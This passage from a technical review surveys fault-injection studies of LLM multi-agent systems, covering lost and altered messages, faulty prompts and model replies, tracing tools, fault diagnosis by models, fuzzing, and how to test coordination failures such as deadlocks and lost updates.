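Without the check, the system never repeated an action, but after every such crash it could not determine whether the action had happened. In the discount example, the task would stay open and every agent that depended on it would keep waiting.

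Some actions don't need an ID to prevent repeats. In a follow-up test with lost or delayed replies, each simpler system repeated 66 of 100 actions. The other 34 were all conditional, such as moving a case to a new state only if it was still in the old one. A second attempt at these actions failed because the first had already changed the state.

The full system handled about 42 actions a second on Linux, compared with 319 for the simplest one. This slowdown matters less for agents that take seconds or minutes to choose each action. More seriously, the full system would not close an action without a saved record of it. When Xu caused saves to fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved.

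The 7,513 trials on each platform reused 96 recorded model replies from 24 constructed cases, so they are much weaker evidence than 7,513 independent cases would be. The trials also ran on one computer and did not test agents competing with one another. They show how to recover A's action, but not whether B would get the lock.

### Lost and damaged messages

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, studied faults in the messages between agents, using more than 29,000 runs. They first built a taxonomy of 29 categories from 31 technical standards and earlier studies. Twenty categories describe where a disturbance begins, such as a damaged cable or a broken connection. Seven describe what the receiving agent sees:

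- a late message
- a missing message
- a readable message with the wrong meaning
- an incomplete or unreadable message
- a repeated message
- an old or out-of-order message
- a message in the wrong format

The last two cover the consequences for the team: execution failures, such as a timeout, and information failures, such as a decision based on an outdated belief.

A network fault does not reliably cause the same fault in a message. In 36% of 3,600 runs, disturbing the network or connection had no recorded effect on what the agent received. Duplicated network packets did not produce duplicate messages, but automatic retries did. To test how agents handle duplicate messages, testers therefore need to duplicate the messages themselves.

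The main experiment injected faults directly into messages in three AutoGen workflows:

- **Sequential:** a planner instructs a worker, whose evidence goes to a verifier and then to an agent that makes the final decision.
- **Hierarchical:** a supervisor delegates to a worker, checks the evidence and makes the decision.
- **Flat:** this is the sequential workflow with an extra path, which sends the worker's evidence straight to the final agent.

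The 100 tasks covered shopping, website administration, an online forum, programming and office work. Each task ran three times for every combination of three models, three workflows and seven conditions (no fault or one of six faults), for a total of 18,900 runs. The fault took effect in 15,882 of the 16,200 runs that should have had one, and 80.2% of those runs failed. The flat workflow succeeded in 53.0% of its faulted runs, compared with 3.3% for the sequential workflow and 3.2% for the hierarchical one.

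The flat workflow's advantage comes largely from the design of the test. Its extra path carried a copy of the evidence made before the injector altered the message, so the final agent still had the unaltered evidence. In a smaller follow-up test, corrupting every path made all 18 flat runs fail. The experiment shows that a second path helps if the fault affects only one path.

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2025) found that a hierarchical structure was the most resilient, with performance falling by 5.5%, compared with 10.5% and 23.7% for two other structures. But the faults in that study were mistakes in agents' answers, and the two agents below the leader exchanged messages, so one could correct the other. The hierarchy in the AutoGen experiment had only one worker and one path for its evidence. Knowing that a team is hierarchical is therefore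 of little help in predicting how well it will cope with a fault.

### Which messages mattered most

The harm from a lost message depended on whether the agents could recover its contents. Zhou and colleagues compared losses at three stages, using only tasks that succeeded when no fault was injected. The table gives success rates on website administration tasks with DeepSeek V4 Flash.

| Workflow | Request to act lost | Tool result lost | Final evidence lost |
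| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| Sequential | 90.7% | 72.2% | 0% |
| Hierarchical | 94.6% | 62.5% | 0% |
| Flat | 87.0% | 75.9% | 94.4% |

On these tasks, the worker looked things up repeatedly, so it often had another chance to find lost information. In the sequential and hierarchical workflows, 110 runs lost a tool result. Of these, 82 later received another table of data, and 74 of those succeeded. The other 28 all failed. By the time the worker sent its final evidence, it had stopped looking things up, so if that message was lost, the run failed unless a second copy was on its way.

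The forum, programming and office tasks had no such repeated lookups. Losing a request or a tool result caused every matched run of those tasks to fail, whatever the workflow.

Partial messages had the highest failure rate of any fault type (85.5%) and late messages the lowest (73.4%), but the order varied with the task. In the flat workflow, changing a message's meaning made 99.6% of shopping runs fail but only 3.1% of programming runs. Removing part of a message made 53.0% of shopping runs and 100% of programming runs fail.

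Some failed runs had correct answers, because some tasks also required the result to rest on specific evidence. One forum run reached the correct final answer but counted as a failure because the verifier had accepted a message with three required fields missing. These failure rates would be lower if only the answers counted.

### Silent failures and protection

In 20.7% of the failures with complete detection records, the run continued without any immediate sign of trouble. About a third of all failures lacked those records, so the true share could be different. It also varied widely by fault:

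| Fault | Share of failures that were silent |
| :- | -: |
| Part of the message missing | 76.2% |
| Meaning changed | 26.3% |
| Old message sent again | 10.0% |
| Request lost | 2.3% |
| Final evidence lost or late | 0% |

A missing message usually causes a timeout or leaves a step unable to run, whereas a partial message can look complete. The flat workflow's extra path prevented many visible failures but few silent ones. Silent failures occurred in 16.6% of flat runs and 17.6% of sequential runs, but they made up 51.6% of all failures in the flat workflow, compared with 18.6% in the sequential one.

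The researchers then tested two kinds of protection. One resends lost requests and ignores duplicates. The other checks that a message contains the required evidence and fetches it again if it's missing. Of the 106 failures that occurred without protection, resending and removing duplicates fixed 72, and checking evidence fixed the other 34. Neither fixed any failure that the other fixed, so a system needs both.

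Together, they rescued all 18 runs in the sequential workflow when only the first delivery of evidence was corrupted, but none when the replacement was corrupted too. To recover, the agent has to get the data again from a source that the fault has not affected.

Switching models helped much less than adding a second path. In a matched set of 1,408 faulted cases, switching models rescued at most 4.5% of failures, while switching to the flat workflow rescued 19.3% to 27.0%.

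### Faults in instructions and model replies

Other tools inject faults into what agents are told and what their models write. *MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) defines 15 faults and three ways of injecting them: changing a prompt, rewriting an agent's output, and rerouting or repeating a message. It tests MetaGPT on programming, Table-Critic on questions about tables, and Camel on online shopping. Its robustness score is the share of tasks a system still solves when a fault is injected, counting only the tasks it solves without one.

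Message faults did the least harm. MetaGPT, the only one of the three with a message system that the researchers could manipulate, kept a score above 93% when messages returned to their sender, arrived many times or went to the wrong agents. Its software filters out such messages, and agents can look up earlier information in a shared message pool. The results probably differ so much from those of the AutoGen experiment because that experiment removed or altered information that agents needed, while these faults added or misdirected messages.

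Bad instructions lowered scores much more. When prompts told agents to trust one another's output without checking it, MetaGPT's score fell to 0%. Under the same fault, Table-Critic, which has an agent that judges answers and sends bad ones back, scored 71% with DeepSeek-V3 but only 6% with the stronger GPT-5. GPT-5 followed the instruction not to check, while DeepSeek-V3 often did not. When the injected fault was an unworkable plan, Table-Critic's review loop kept its score above 89%, while MetaGPT's fell to 44% with DeepSeek-V3 and 56% with GPT-5.

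AgentChaos, a tool from IntelligentDDS, alters the replies that agents receive from their models. According to its code page, it intercepts web traffic between the agents and the model provider, so developers do not have to change the agents' code. It can return an error, time out, empty the reply, cut it short, garble its text, or return it in the wrong format. Applying these six faults to either text or tool calls, with four timing patterns, gives 48 configurations. Another 17 combine faults or vary their position.

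The AgentChaos website, *Evaluate agent robustness before deployment*, reports how far the share of correct programs fell on HumanEval, a set of coding problems. The figures are in percentage points, averaged over the faults.

| Model | MapCoder (pipeline) | MAD (debate) | AutoGen (conversation) | EvoMAC (repeated revision) |
| :- | -: | -: | -: | -: |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.6 | 24.2 | 19.4 | 18.5 |
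| GPT-5.2 | 49.3 | 18.3 | 21.4 | 23.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 46.5 | 17.7 | 15.4 | 19.9 |
| Seed-1.8 | 46.8 | 19.1 | 20.0 | 20.6 |

MapCoder lost the most with every model, but EvoMAC lost the least with Claude and the second most with the other three models. These figures contradict the website's conclusion that the systems rank the same with every model. They support a narrower conclusion, that MapCoder was much more fragile than the other systems.

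Shortened replies did more damage than outright errors, which systems can detect and retry. They were also hard to diagnose afterwards, with only 4.3% accuracy. Like partial messages, they were missing some content, but the rest still looked valid.

### Matching runs when models are random

If an injected fault appears in the trace, developers can follow its effects. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) presents llmmas-otel, a tool that records traces and injects faults. Developers can target a particular agent, phase or message channel. The tool can delay, drop or shorten messages, and it can delay tool and model calls or make them fail or return malformed output. It marks the affected span with the type of fault and the rule that triggered it. Support for coordination and memory faults is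 planned but not yet available.

The researchers added a one-second delay to a model call or a message and measured how much longer the whole run took. They ran 30 programming tasks five times under each condition. In a simple system with a planner and a coder, delaying a model call added 1.05 seconds on average and delaying a message added 1.3. In ChatDev, the same delays added an average of 48 and 59 seconds.

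Seyedghorban and colleagues conclude that small delays can cascade through a complex workflow, but chance could also explain the slowdown. The delay did not change the text of any message, so it should have had little effect on later work unless it triggered a timeout. The median for the delayed message was only 6.6 seconds, so a few long runs must account for much of the average. If ChatDev's run times had a standard deviation of five minutes, the difference between two sets of 150 identical runs would have a standard error of about 35 seconds. Comparing two sets of fault-free runs would show how much of the slowdown was ordinary variation.

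Randomness also affects *MAS-FIRE*'s robustness score. If a system has an 80% chance of solving each task, about a fifth of the tasks it solves once will fail on the next attempt, even with no fault. The system would therefore score about 80% under a harmless fault. This matters most for Camel, which solved only 33% to 38% of its tasks without a fault.

Researchers can reduce the variation between runs in several ways. Xu replayed recorded model replies, which made the inputs identical but meant the test couldn't show how a model would react to the fault. Iannillo and colleagues fixed the random seeds that control when faults fire, but the models still varied. Zhou and colleagues ran each condition three times and counted changes from failure to success and from success to failure. When the final evidence was lost, moving from the sequential to the flat workflow turned 584 failures into successes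 and no successes into failures, a difference too consistent to be chance.

Detecting smaller effects takes many more runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 10% to 15%, a tester would need about 680 independent runs with the fault and 680 without it.

### Can a model identify the fault?

Researchers can also give a model a trace with a known fault and ask it what went wrong. Zhang, Li and colleagues did this in *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) with AgentChaosBench, which is separate from AgentChaos. They ran five multi-agent systems on five inputs each, once without a fault and once with each of ten faults, producing 275 traces. They then removed the injection marks and asked five models to name the fault and the component responsible.

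The best model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, named the right fault in 24.8% of the faulty traces, compared with about 9% for random guessing. It identified the right component in 31% and got both right in 22%. It recognized 22 of the 25 normal traces as normal. Explicit errors were easiest to diagnose. The model's top three guesses included the correct answer for 24 of 25 tool failures, but for only one of 25 cases in which a safety check wrongly approved a request, because the false approval looked like a real one.

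It also missed most loops, naming them among its top three guesses in only two of 25 cases. In this benchmark, an "infinite loop" is a tool call that repeats at least three times with the same input, not a cycle of delegation. A program that counted identical calls would flag all 25, since Zhang and colleagues used that test to confirm the fault had occurred. It might also flag agents that were properly checking for updates. Zhang and colleagues did not test such a program, so the low scores measure how well general-purpose models identify faults from traces, not how well monitors work.

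Adding a normal trace of the same task helped with some faults. With one, Qwen3-14B named the slow tool in its top three guesses more often, by 35 percentage points. But real operators seldom have a normal run of the same job. Repeating the diagnosis on the same traces changed 48% of DeepSeek's top answers but hardly changed its overall accuracy.

### Searching for failures without choosing a fault

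Fuzzing runs a program many times with varied inputs or settings to find failures that nobody predicted. Hui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE*, adapted it to multi-agent systems:

1. A model reads the source code and writes down what each agent should do, which agents may follow one another, and when the run should end.
2. It also lists the behaviors and sequences of agents that a test should cover.
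3. The fuzzer changes an agent's model, its temperature (how random its output is) or, where the design allows, the starting order of the agents.
4. Changes that lead to new behavior become more likely in later tests.
5. One model compares the logs with the written expectations, and another reviews the failures it reports.

In 16 small AutoGen applications, *FLARE* found 61 failures, including 11 that involved how a run ended. Three general fuzzers each found between two and six failures, all of them crashes. In one application, four agents made a short video, and the last was supposed to finish the video and then end the run. No message was lost and no model gave a bad answer, but a setting prevented any agent from speaking twice in a row, so the last agent could not end the run and got stuck in a loop.

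The number of failures reported depends partly on the model that judges them. *FLARE* reported 56 failures other than crashes with GPT-4.1 as the judge and 67 with Gemini 3 Pro. Hui and colleagues checked the written expectations by hand and found 61 of 64 parts correct, but they do not report a similar check of the failures.

Real deadlocks may also have gone uncounted. With one of the general fuzzers, deadlocks forced a shutdown before the logs were saved, so the results show zero coverage instead of a failure. Hui and colleagues do not say whether the application or the fuzzer caused the deadlocks.

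### Few tools inject coordination faults

Most of these tools break a message, a model reply or a tool. The table shows how close each comes to reproducing the failures that happen when agents wait for one another or change the same data.

| Study or tool | Main faults | Closest coordination fault |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Zhou and colleagues | Lost, late, partial or altered messages | An old message sent again |
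| Jia and colleagues | Bad prompts, plans, outputs and message routes | Messages returned to their sender, and plans with circular dependencies |
| AgentChaos | Failed or damaged model replies | An old model reply sent again |
| Seyedghorban and colleagues | Delays, losses and errors | A delay aimed at one agent |
| Xu | Crashes, lost replies and repeated requests | A crash during a recorded action |
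| Zhang and colleagues | Tool, model, message and safety-check faults | A task sent to the wrong agent |
| Iannillo and colleagues | Tool errors, delays and wrong results | A tool that never replies |

None of the seven makes agents compete for a lock or write to the same item at the same time. Only *MAS-FIRE* injects anything like a delegation cycle, and its evidence is limited because MetaGPT filtered out the returned messages and the circular plans were scored together with other unworkable plans. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) applies chaos engineering to agents that use tools but doesn't test contention between agents. TraceFix's tests did combine injected faults with agents that used locks.

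A delay at the right moment can cause a race, so coordination tests do not always need a new kind of fault. To test for a lost update, a tester could let agents A and B read the same version of a file, hold A's write until B has saved its own edit, and then release A's write. A sound system would reject A's write or keep both edits. To test for a deadlock, the tester could delay each agent's request for its second lock until both agents hold their first. To test for a delegation cycle, the tester could change an agent's reply so that it hands the task back to the agent that started it, and check that a hop counter or list of ancestors stops the loop.

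An injected delay has to end when the other agent acts, not after a fixed number of seconds, because an agent's speed varies from run to run. In Zheng and colleagues' database experiment, a check just before the write looked almost perfectly safe until they forced a change between the check and the write.
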